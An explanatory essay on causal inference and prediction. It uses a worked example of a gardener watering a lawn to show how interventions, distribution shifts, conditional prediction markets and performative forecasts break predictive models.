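# Why predictive models fail when someone acts on the world they describe

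## The wet lawn and the gardener

A predictor is a model that outputs a value or a probability for a target from observed inputs. Weather services use them to turn pressure readings into a chance of rain, hospitals to turn blood tests into a risk of heart failure, and trading firms to guess the next price from the last few thousand orders. Most modern predictors are built by searching for the model that best matches the training data, a record of past cases that contains both the inputs and the target. Such a model can be very accurate as long as new cases arise the way the old ones did, but it can fail badly, even though the model itself hasn't changed, once someone acts to change its inputs.

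*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) states that a statistical model's predictions are accurate only while the experimental conditions stay identical, and that an intervention can make them arbitrarily inaccurate. One of its examples is the number of storks, which predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. If a government bred more storks, the birth rate would not rise, though a model fitted to the old figures might predict that it would.

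The same failure occurs in an example with quantities small enough to work out by hand. Each morning, someone looks out of the window and infers from the grass whether it has rained. The inference is good until a gardener starts watering the lawn.

### The unwatered lawn

Suppose that rain falls on 30% of days. The lawn is wet on 95% of rainy days, since a light shower sometimes dries off before anyone looks, and on 5% of rainless days, because of dew. Nobody waters it. These figures describe the lawn's data-generating process, meaning the set of real mechanisms that produce the data, both the data in the training record and the data the model meets in use. A mechanism is the way one variable arises from its direct causes: the weather produces rain, and rain wets the grass. A causal graph is a diagram of such a process, with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects.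 The lawn's graph has a single arrow:

rain → wet lawn

Over 1,000 days the record would come out, on average, as follows.

| | Wet lawn | Dry lawn | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| No rain | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| All days | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Write P(A | B) for the probability of A among the cases where B holds. Then

P(rain | wet) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.285 / 0.320 = 0.89

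P(rain | dry) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.015 / 0.680 = 0.02

A predictor fitted to enough days of this record gives a 0.89 probability of rain when the lawn is wet in the morning and 0.02 when it is dry. The cruder rule that a wet lawn means rain and a dry lawn means no rain is right on 285 rainy days and 665 rainless ones, or 95% of the 1,000 days. Guessing "no rain" every day would be right 70% of the time.

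Counting right and wrong answers ignores how confident a forecast was, so forecasters often use log loss instead. On each day, take the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, take its natural logarithm, and change the sign; log loss is the average over all days, in units called nats. A perfect forecast scores zero, and a confident mistake costs a great deal. A rainy day with a wet lawn costs 0.12 nats here, a rainless day with a wet lawn costs 2.21, a rainy day with a dry lawn costs 3.81, and a rainless day with a dry lawn costs 0.02. Weighted by how often each happens,

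0.285 × 0.12 + 0.035 × 2.21 + 0.015 × 3.81 + 0.665 × 0.02 = 0.18

No forecaster who sees only the lawn can beat 0.18 in the long run. A constant forecast of 30%, which ignores the lawn, scores 0.61.

### The gardener starts to water

Now a gardener wets the lawn every day, before anyone looks out, whatever the weather. This is an intervention, a deliberate action that replaces or alters a variable's usual mechanism. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation do(X = x) means setting X to x by action, rather than observing that X equals x. The gardener's action is do(lawn = wet), or do(wet) for short.

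To find the chance of rain under this action, start from the unwatered lawn and change only what the gardener changes. Without him, the probability of a rainy day with a wet lawn is a product of two factors, one for each mechanism:

P(rain and wet) = P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 0.30 × 0.95

The hose overrides the second factor. The lawn is now wet with probability 1, rain or no rain. The first factor stays at 0.30, because a hose has no effect on clouds. So

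P(rain | do(wet)) = P(rain) = 0.30

In the causal graph, the gardener has removed the arrow from rain to the lawn. The grass carried information about the weather only because rain made it wet, so now it carries none.

The predictor's only input is whether the lawn is wet, and that input has the same value whether the water came from a hose or from rain. It now outputs 0.89 every morning and never the 0.02 it gives for a dry lawn.

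| | Nobody waters | Gardener waters daily |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of rain on a wet day | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Predictor's output on a wet day | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "Wet means rain" is right on | 95% of days | 30% of days |
| "No rain", guessed every day, is right on | 70% of days | 70% of days |
| Log loss of the predictor | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| Log loss of a constant 30% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The new log loss is 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.70 × 2.21 = 1.58. A single mistake costs what it always did, 2.21 nats for a wet lawn without rain. But there used to be 35 such days in 1,000, and there are now 700. The two forecasts that ignore the lawn do exactly as well as before, since the weather has not changed, and both now beat the predictor that uses it. (A gardener who waters on some days only, or only in dry weather, would produce other figures.)

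### Why a larger sample gives the same model

More data or a more careful fit would not have prevented the failure, because 0.89 is the correct conditional probability on the unwatered lawn. A sample of 1,000 days contains about 320 wet ones, which gives a standard error of about 0.017. A million days would reduce the standard error to roughly 0.0006. The additional data would bring the estimate closer to 0.89 but would not reduce the gap between 0.89 and 0.30.

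Lopez-Paz (2016) gives a numerical version of this point in *From Dependence to Causation*. A hidden quantity z varies around an average of zero, x is always 5z, and y is x + 5z. Anyone who sees x = 1 can work out that z is 0.2 and therefore that y is 2. If someone instead sets x to 1, z still varies around zero, so y averages 1. Lopez-Paz draws a million samples in each case, and his estimates of the average of y are close to these values. The first million samples don't help to estimate the second average, because z determined x in all of them.

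According to statistical theory, some learning methods reach the lowest achievable error with enough data. Schölkopf and colleagues explain that this result applies to data drawn independently from a single distribution, and that an intervention changes the distribution.

There is a further reason why the record of an unwatered lawn cannot settle what watering does. One can split the table of 1,000 days in two ways:

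P(rain) × P(wet | rain) = 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285

P(wet) × P(rain | wet) = 0.32 × 0.89 = 0.285

The first split matches a graph with an arrow from rain to the lawn, and the second matches a graph with an arrow from the lawn to rain. Both reproduce every cell of the table, but read as causal claims, they give different predictions for what happens when the gardener wets the lawn. On the first graph the chance of rain stays at 0.30, and on the second it rises to 0.89. Choosing the first graph requires knowledge about clouds and grass that is not in the table.

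Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Causal Machine Learning* with the example of a farmer who models season, rain, sprinkler and slippery pavement. The farmer can reverse the arrows, so that slipperiness is upstream of rain, and keep the same statistical independencies. The reversed graph is adequate for pure statistics but fails as a guide to action, because making the pavement slippery doesn't cause rain.

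The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* turns this into a test. A conditional probability describes a causal mechanism if it is the same when somebody sets the condition as when somebody observes it. The chance that a light is on, given that the switch is up, normally passes, because the light is as likely to be on when someone flicks the switch up as when someone finds it up. The chance that the switch is up, given that the light is off, fails if making the light go off some other way would give no information about the switch. On the lawn, P(wet | rain) passes because the grass would be wet 95% of the time if someone could make it rain, just as it is when rain comes by itself. P(rain | wet), the one quantity that the predictor learned, fails because it is 0.89 when someone observes that the grass is wet and 0.30 when someone makes it wet.

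The predictor arguably did not fail, since it still gives the correct frequency of past rain when the lawn is wet and nobody waters. Kaddour and colleagues distinguish the observational distribution, which gives the probabilities of events when nobody intervenes, from the interventional distribution, which gives the probabilities after somebody has. The predictor accurately summarizes the observational distribution, but once the gardener arrives, its user needs the interventional one. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) treats a causal model as a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, including the observational distribution for the case of no intervention. Training on an unwatered lawn supplies only the observational distribution, and the user cannot tell from the output 0.89 alone which distribution it came from.

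### Pearl's sprinkler

The gardener is a variant of Pearl's sprinkler example, which *The Mechanization of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2021), the printed text of a 2012 lecture, traces to his books of 1988 and 2000. The example has five yes-or-no variables: whether it is the dry season, rain has fallen, the sprinkler has run, the pavement is wet, and the pavement is slippery. Pearl imagines questioning a machine about the scene. If the machine is told that the sprinkler is off, it should raise its estimate of the chance of rain. If someone turns the sprinkler on, it should predict a wet pavement but leave its estimate of rain unchanged, because "there is a difference between seeing and doing".

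Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, a conference paper of 1995 that went online in 2013, set the example out in full. The season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. Rain and sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement may be slippery. Each variable has its own equation, and the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product of five factors:

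P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

To work out what happens when somebody turns the sprinkler on, Galles and Pearl delete the sprinkler's equation and write "sprinkler = on" in its place. The third factor drops out:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler = on) × P(slippery | wet)

Only the wetness and slipperiness of the pavement can respond to the action, because the sprinkler affects no other variables. Someone who only sees the sprinkler running keeps all five factors and can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained. The season is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together.

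How the sprinkler was turned on therefore matters as much as whether it is on. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2025) replaces the season with a weather sensor that turns the sprinkler on when it is sunny. A running sprinkler is then evidence of sun, unless someone turned it on by hand. *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025) considers turning the sprinkler off. Seeing that the sprinkler is off makes cloud, and therefore rain, more likely, but turning it off by hand is not evidence of either.

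The gap between seeing and doing can be as wide as probabilities allow. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example in which two variables copy a common cause that occurs with probability p. Seeing the first variable at 1 makes it certain that the second is also 1, but setting the first to 1 leaves the second with probability p of being 1. If p is 0.30, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.30, the same as for the lawn if rain always wetted it and nothing else did. The difference between seeing and setting is a classical result, and the paper contributes a computer-checked proof of it within a more abstract theory.

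In Pearl's sprinkler network, the householder acts on a cause of wetness, and the misleading correlation comes from a common cause, the season. The gardener acts on the wetness itself, which is an effect of the rain, and the graph has no common cause. The calculation is the same in both cases and consists of removing the arrows into whatever the person sets and leaving the rest. Schölkopf and colleagues give an example like the gardener's, in which open umbrellas suggest rain but closing them does not stop it. *Generative Flow Networks* gives another, a barometer whose needle somebody moves by hand.

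The example closest to the gardener is a puzzle about a broken bottle, which Pearl includes in the same lecture. Suppose a program has two rules: wet grass means that it has rained, and smashing a certain bottle will wet the grass. If the program chains these rules, it will conclude that breaking the bottle means it rained. Each rule is sensible alone, but the program wrongly joins a rule about what an action causes to a rule about what an observer may conclude. Pearl (1987) had already separated these two kinds of rule with the example of a fire. "Fire is typically accompanied by smoke" describes events in the world, whereas "smoke normally suggests fire" describes how people reason about them. "Wet means rain" is a rule of the second kind. The predictor's 0.89 comes from the same mistake, with a hose in place of the bottle.

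### Four routes to failure

The gardener waters to help the grass and has never seen a forecast. An outside intervention like his is one of four ways someone's action can make a predictive model fail. Second, a forecast can change its own outcome, as it may when the gardener reads it before deciding whether to water. Third, a trader's own orders can move the price that a model has forecast. Fourth, people can adapt to a rule once they know it. If they are rewarded for a wet lawn, they have a reason to wet it.

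## Which predictions survive which interventions

The gardener ruins the lawn as evidence of rain, but he does not ruin every prediction about the garden. Suppose that a grass path crosses the lawn. It is slippery on 80% of days when the lawn is wet and never when the lawn is dry. Anyone who predicts a slippery path from a wet lawn will be right just as often after the gardener arrives, because wet grass is equally slippery whether the water came from a hose or a cloud. The causal graph now has two arrows:

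rain → wet lawn → slippery path

Whether a prediction survives depends on which mechanism the gardener changes and where that mechanism lies in the graph relative to the model's inputs and target.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual classification, in which X stands for the inputs and Y for the target. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, as when a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones. In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but has the same symptoms at both. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, for example because a new treatment protocol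 alters what happens to patients with given features. Strictly, P(X) should stay constant in a concept shift, but the term is also used more loosely for cases where P(X) changes too.

A rainier season would be a label shift for the model that infers rain from the grass. If it rained on 50% of days instead of 30%, rain would wet the lawn as reliably as before, but P(rain | wet) would rise from 0.89 to 0.95. Anyone who knew the new frequency of rain could correct the model's estimate with one line of arithmetic.

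Watering does more damage. It leaves P(rain) at 0.30 but changes both P(wet | rain) and P(rain | wet), so it is a concept shift in the looser sense. Butler and colleagues call it, more precisely, an anti-causal features shift, in which P(Y) stays the same and P(X | Y) changes. Their example is new imaging equipment that produces different pictures of the same disease. For the model that predicts a slippery path from a wet lawn, however, watering causes only a covariate shift, because the lawn is wet more often but the probability of a slippery path given a wet lawn is still 80%.

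These names describe how the probabilities changed, but different causes can produce the same change. On the lawn, a month of heavy dew could produce the same morning record as a gardener. P(Y | X) may change because a mechanism changed, because a hidden common cause became more frequent, or because the record now contains a different selection of cases. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that works at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently and give more weight to the training cases that resemble the new patients, a standard remedy for covariate shift. This barely helps because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. The right repair is to calibrate the monitors.

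### One mechanism at a time

The calculation for the watered lawn replaced P(wet | rain) and kept P(rain), on the assumption that an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Schölkopf and colleagues build on the same idea, which they call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. If the parts of a model correspond to physical mechanisms, many of them should work equally well in a new environment, and the learner should need to adapt only a few.

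The assumption is plausible for hoses and clouds, but it would fail if the gardener put a soapy moss killer in the water. That would change both how often the grass is wet and how slippery it is when wet. Butler and colleagues write that such shifts in several components at once are "more common than not in healthcare".

It can also be hard to tell how many mechanisms an action affects. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a lung cancer diagnosis partly from weight loss. If a health service screens more people, it finds some cancers earlier, before the patients have lost much weight. Butler and colleagues represent this with a single arrow from the screening policy to weight loss. But screening also affects who gets a diagnosis and when, so the diagram arguably needs a second arrow from the policy to the diagnosis the model predicts.

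### The separation rule

To find out whether a prediction survives, draw the causal graph and add a node for the intervention, with an arrow into the variable whose mechanism it changes:

rain → wet lawn → slippery path

gardener → wet lawn

The new node is a label for the watering regime: nobody waters, someone waters daily, and so on. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call such a graph a selection diagram. The extra arrow means that the marked mechanism may vary in any way at all from one environment to another. A prediction is stable, in their terms, if the regime makes no difference to the target once the inputs are known:

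P(target | inputs) = P(target | inputs, gardener)

This equation is guaranteed to hold if the graph separates the gardener node from the target, given the inputs. The two nodes are separated if every path between them is closed, whichever way its arrows point. Two cases are intuitive. In a chain such as rain → wet lawn → slippery path, information flows from one end to the other until someone observes the middle variable, which closes the path. Someone who already knows that the lawn is wet learns nothing more about the slipperiness from hearing that it rained. A common cause works the same way. In Pearl's example, the season links the sprinkler to the rain only for an observer who doesn't know the season.

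A collider is a variable on a path where two arrows meet head to head, as in gardener → wet lawn ← rain. Unlike other variables on a path, a collider keeps the path closed until someone observes the collider or any of its effects.

Suppose the gardener tosses a coin each morning and waters if it lands heads. The coin and the rain are independent, since the chance of rain is 0.30 after either heads or tails. But they are dependent among mornings when the lawn is wet. If the coin landed heads on such a morning, the lawn would have been wet anyway, so the chance of rain is still 0.30. If it landed tails, rain is the likely explanation, and the chance is 0.89.

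The rule gives the following results for four predictions. The last two columns show the size of the change when the gardener waters daily.

| Target and input | Separated from the gardener? | Nobody waters | Gardener waters daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, given a wet lawn | No | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Wet lawn, given no rain | No | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Slippery path, given no rain | No | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Slippery path, given a wet lawn | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |

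Predicting rain from the lawn's wetness fails because wetness is a collider, affected by both rain and the gardener, and the model conditions on it. Predicting wetness from rain fails because the gardener directly affects wetness, the target. Predicting the path's slipperiness from rain fails because the gardener affects the path through the lawn, and this chain stays open when the model doesn't condition on the lawn's wetness. The prediction in the last row survives because its model does condition on wetness, which closes the chain.

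Building a model on causes and avoiding effects is not enough, because in two of the three failures the input is rain, a real cause of the target. A cause is a safe input when the change happens to the cause itself. In the rainier season, rain still wets the lawn 95% of the time and the path is still slippery on 76% of rainy days. Using a cause as an input gives no protection when someone alters the target's own mechanism or anything between the cause and the target. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if the extra arrow points at the target, no set of inputs gives a stable prediction. Butler and colleagues describe an example, the redefinition of sepsis. Doctors used to identify sepsis by signs of inflammation and now use signs of organ dysfunction, so the same patient with the same readings may count as a case under only one of the definitions.

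Leaving out the variable that someone tampers with may not help either. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the hospital does not record, raises the risk of cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. How readily they do so varies between hospitals. The graph therefore contains this path:

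prescribing policy → aspirin ← smoking → lung cancer

Aspirin is a collider, so a model that uses it opens the path, and its predictions depend on local prescribing habits. If the modeller drops aspirin and keeps chest pain, the path is still open, because chest pain is an effect of aspirin. Of the predictions that simply condition on recorded inputs, the only stable one ignores both and gives every patient the average risk. (Subbaswamy and colleagues go on to construct a predictor of another kind, from an interventional distribution, that can use both.)

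### Two gardeners

Without separation, a prediction is not guaranteed to survive an intervention, but the size of the failure depends on when the gardener waters. It differs, for example, between a gardener who tosses a coin to decide and one who waters on every rainless day.

With the coin, the lawn is wet on all of the watered days and behaves as before on the rest. The chance that it is wet becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975 on rainy days and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525 on rainless ones. So

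P(rain | wet) = (0.30 × 0.975) / (0.30 × 0.975 + 0.70 × 0.525) = 0.2925 / 0.66 = 0.44

The other gardener leaves rainy days alone, so the lawn is wet on 95% of them, and he makes it wet on all the others:

P(rain | wet) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985 = 0.29

| | Nobody waters | Waters on a random half of days | Waters on every rainless day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn is wet on | 32% of days | 66% of days | 98.5% of days |
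| P(rain \| wet) | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| P(rain \| dry) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| "Wet means rain, dry means no rain" is right on | 95% of days | 62.5% of days | 28.5% of days |
| Log loss of the old predictor | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.64 |
| Log loss after refitting to the new regime | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

When a coin flip decides the watering, the old predictor is still right about dry lawns but not wet ones. A dry lawn still means a 0.02 chance of rain, because random watering removes half of the dry-lawn days with rain and half of those without. The rule did not guarantee this, as the other gardener shows. When he is at work, the only dry mornings are the 15 in 1,000 when a light shower dried off before anyone looked. A dry lawn then means it certainly rained, but the predictor still outputs 0.02.

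Refitting the model to the watered lawn helps when a coin decides the watering, but barely helps when the gardener watches the sky. With the coin, the refitted model scores 0.49, better than the 0.61 for a constant forecast of 30%, so the grass still helps predict rain. With the gardener, it scores 0.59, because he waters exactly when it has not rained and the grass looks nearly the same on rainy and rainless mornings.

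### Graphs that fit the same table

The separation rule can be applied only if the graph is already known. The table of 1,000 unwatered days fits an arrow in either direction between rain and the wet lawn, and the rule gives the wrong guarantee if the arrow is wrong. If wetness caused rain, the only path from the gardener to the rain would be gardener → wet lawn → rain, and a model that observed the lawn would close it. The rule would then imply that a wet lawn still predicts rain just as well when the gardener uses the hose, which is false.

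Simplicity does not distinguish the two graphs either, because each needs three numbers. One needs P(rain), P(wet | rain) and P(wet | no rain), and the other needs P(wet), P(rain | wet) and P(rain | dry). Choosing between them requires information from outside the table, most commonly knowledge of timing. The rain fell during the night and the grass was wet in the morning, so the wetness cannot have caused the rain. Timing does not rule out a hidden common cause, though.

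An experiment in which the gardener tosses his coin to decide whether to water is more decisive. Of 100 days on which he watered, it should have rained on about 30 if rain causes wetness, and on about 89 if wetness causes rain.

Data from a second environment can help identify the causal direction even when nobody randomized anything. Suppose we have records from before and after the coin-tossing gardener started, but no note of which days he watered. If rain causes the wet lawn, only the wetting mechanism has changed, since P(rain) is 0.30 in both records. Reversing the arrow requires two mechanisms to have changed, because P(wet) rose from 0.32 to 0.66 and P(rain | wet) fell from 0.89 to 0.44. These changes must also be just the right size to keep P(rain) at 0.30. Someone who accepts that interventions usually change one mechanism at a time will prefer the first reading.

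A third variable can also reveal the direction of an arrow. If the gardener who waters by coin toss keeps a log, watering and rain will be unrelated over all days but strongly related among wet mornings. A collider produces this pattern, and neither a chain nor a common cause does. Concluding from it that rain causes wetness requires assuming that no hidden variable affects both and that no two influences cancel exactly. The log of the gardener who watches the sky would not show the pattern, since his watering depends on the rain. Schölkopf and colleagues say that methods for learning causes from observation exist, but that the task often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene.

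### Conditional prediction markets

People sometimes treat a conditional probability from a market as advice about what to do. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents suggests a 40% chance. A conditional market refunds every trade unless a stated action takes place, so its price is an estimate of P(outcome | action). The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments choose policies this way, in a system he calls futarchy. Voters would decide which outcomes matter, and the government would adopt the policies that traders expect to bring them about.

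The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, objected that such prices give the probability of an outcome on seeing an action, and a decision needs the probability on taking it. One of the examples is a market, played for points, on whether someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022. The price was 18% on condition that NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other prices put a launch at 6% overall and a declaration at 5%, which implies

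P(launch | no declaration) = (0.06 − 0.05 × 0.18) / 0.95 = 0.054

Dynomight thinks a no-fly zone probably would more than triple the risk, as the market prices suggest, but the prices alone don't establish this. Traders would set the same prices if the zone were harmless and declaring it merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to send tanks as well. Similarly, a market in rain conditional on a wet lawn would correctly trade at 89 cents, even though watering the lawn doesn't cause rain.

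The 2015 blog post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives a starker hypothetical example. The chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2/7 whichever of two candidates someone installs as president, but the chance given that a candidate wins differs between the two.

Hanson accepts that this can happen but disputes how much it matters. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices do not contain. His example is a company that may dismiss its chief executive. Speculators know only a range of possible share prices with and without him, whereas the board knows the exact figures when it decides. Because the board's choice reveals what it knew, the conditional prices can favour keeping an executive whom speculators would dismiss on their own information. Hanson suggests letting insiders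 trade, announcing in advance when the decision will come, or letting the market price determine the decision. Each is meant to remove the hidden common cause of the action and the outcome from the graph. He adds that he had to pick a worst case to get a reversal and that the problem is "rare overall". He bases the claim of rarity on varying the correlation in the same stylized diagram, which doesn't show how often real boards or governments act on private information.

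In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight argues against the most ambitious of these proposals, which is to put the market in charge. Suppose there are two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point, but a trader should pay more for coin B because the way it lands might be revealed during trading. If it always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

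Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market and arranged to reveal coin B's nature a day before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to 90%, and that additional markets meant to correct the price did not. The article calls the set-up artificial, because real decisions seldom come with exactly known odds and a scheduled revelation. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which endangers elected governments but which nobody takes as proof that elections cannot work. In a later Manifold game, traders used conditional markets to choose moves at rock paper scissors and beat their opponent 4–3, though the article doubts that this was a meaningful test.

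Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quotes Dynomight's concession that the prices in Bailey's market were right by the time it closed. His own reply is that the bias needs a particular sequence: traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides on the basis of that information. He also takes up a variant by Dynomight in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that coin B's nature comes out, so the two are equally likely to happen first. A trader who pays x for coin B breaks even when

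x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x)

which gives 74 cents, as long as coin B has the higher price whenever the market closes before the truth is out. The damage is slight here, since the coins are nearly equal. But the same sum for a coin B with only a 45% chance of being the heads coin gives 62 cents, still more than coin A's 60. If the market closed before the truth came out, it would choose a 45% chance of heads over a 60% chance.

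Hanson's remedy is to hold a separate market just before each moment at which a decision is possible, with "wait" as one of the options, so that no news can arrive between the pricing and the decision. A commenter on Dynomight's essay argued that a refund protects a buyer only while the option looks unlikely to win, so unlikely options may be mispriced while the best option still has the highest price. That seems right if no news is due, but the 45% coin shows what can happen if some is. Dynomight replied to similar objections that trading itself produces news, because other people know things that a given trader does not, and anyone told the closing price in advance would revise their estimate. Dynomight also asked Hanson whether he claims that prices converge to P(outcome | do(action)). Hanson did not confirm this, but answered that they converge to whichever conditional estimate is most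 profitable, and that this is the one to use in making decisions.

Changing the payout formula will not fix a market that refunds everyone whenever the price ends below some cutoff. Dynomight proves this by comparing two traders who agree about every case in which the bets go ahead but disagree about the cases in which they are cancelled. No payout formula can make them bid differently, because neither wins or loses anything when the bets are cancelled.

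Economists and computer scientists had reached a similar conclusion by studying manipulation. Recent papers, including *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), credit the main result to Othman and Sandholm (2010). *Carroll Mechanisms* summarizes it as showing that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may gain by causing a worse option to win. Suppose one policy has a 60% chance of success and a correct price of 60 cents, while another has a 50% chance but trades at 20 cents. A trader who corrects the second price to 50 cents earns nothing, because the first policy wins and the market refunds her. If she instead pushes it to 61 cents, the second policy wins, and she has paid about 41 cents on average for contracts worth 50. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) concludes more generally that, whatever scoring rule the market uses, always choosing the option with the highest price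 does not always reward honest forecasts.

Randomizing the decision avoids both problems, as the coin did in the lawn example. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2014) showed that honest forecasting is the best policy exactly when the decision-maker commits to giving every option some chance of being chosen and scales the payoffs in inverse proportion to that chance. Dynomight describes a simple version for a market that selects only proposals priced above 25%. A proposal below that price still has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, with stakes ten times as large if it is selected. A trader then expects the same gain from an accurate bet whether or not the price is above 25%.

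This means that somebody must sometimes take an action that the market rates as inferior. One of Dynomight's schemes limits the harm by rolling a 20-sided die. On 19 of the results, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, and on the remaining one, the bets count and a coin flip decides. But traders have little reason to tie up money in a bet that will probably be refunded when they could earn interest on it elsewhere. The Manifold article identifies this weakness in conditional markets generally.

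Hanson prefers to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a market has approved, because occasionally skipping a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one. He says this helps only with estimates of what happens when a proposal is rejected. Even then, the bets would probably have to be conditional on the rejection being random, a point raised by a reader's question. If the market approves half of all proposals, then out of every 1,000, 500 are rejected on their merits and another 25 at random, so fewer than 5% of the rejections reflected in the price are random.

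## Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far the gardener has watered without reading any forecast. Suppose he now subscribes to one. Each evening a service predicts how moist the lawn will be the next morning, and he waters less when the figure is high. The causal graph becomes

forecast → watering → moisture

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If a gardener sees a forecast that her lawn will be wet, she leaves the hose off and the lawn ends up drier. This forecast is self-defeating, because publishing it makes it less likely to come true. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. If a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and therefore charges her a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. Both are cases of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data later used to evaluate it.

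The problem is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(f) be the outcome after someone publishes the forecast f. R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, so if R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast. The forecast at that point comes true when published.

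### Retraining the moisture forecast

The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but a forecaster still has to find it. The usual method is retraining, in which the forecaster publishes a forecast, collects the data that follow, fits a new model to them, and repeats the process.

Measure moisture in points above the level at which grass begins to wilt, so that a negative value means wilting. The service's model has a single parameter θ, the figure that it publishes every evening for a month. At the end of the month the service replaces θ with whatever figure would have had the smallest average squared error on that month's readings, which is their mean. Suppose that the gardener responds so that

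mean moisture = 10 − 0.5θ

A forecast of 10 leads to a mean of 5. The service then publishes 5, which leads to a mean of 7.5, and so on. If the gardener responds three times as strongly, so that the mean is 10 − 1.5θ, the sequence is very different.

| Month | Forecast if mean is 10 − 0.5θ | Forecast if mean is 10 − 1.5θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | −16.25 |
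| 5 | 6.88 | 34.38 |
| Eventually | 6.67 | no limit |

With the first gardener, the forecasts settle at 6.67, which comes true because 10 − 0.5 × 6.67 = 6.67. With the second, a forecast of 4 would come true, since 10 − 1.5 × 4 = 4, but retraining moves the forecasts away from 4 unless the service's first forecast is exactly 4.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020, gave this process a general form. Let θ stand for all of a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using the model with those parameters. D is called the distribution map. In causal terms, D(θ) is the interventional distribution for do(parameters = θ). If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, then its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

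PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

θ* minimizes, over all θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ*)

In this definition, the data stay fixed at D(θ*) while the candidate models vary, so retraining a stable model gives the same model back.

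Stable and optimal models can differ, as a small addition to the first garden shows. When the forecast is high, the gardener waters little and the moisture depends mostly on the weather, so it should vary more from day to day. Let its variance be 3θ. The average squared error of a forecast is the variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean:

PR(θ) = 3θ + (θ − (10 − 0.5θ))² = 3θ + (1.5θ − 10)²

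At the stable forecast of 6.67, the second term is zero and the risk is 20. The risk is lowest at θ = 6, where the variance is 18 and the mean is 7, for a total of 18 + 1 = 19. This optimal forecast is one point too low on average, but it leads the gardener to water more, which keeps the moisture steadier and lowers the variance by more than the error adds to the risk.

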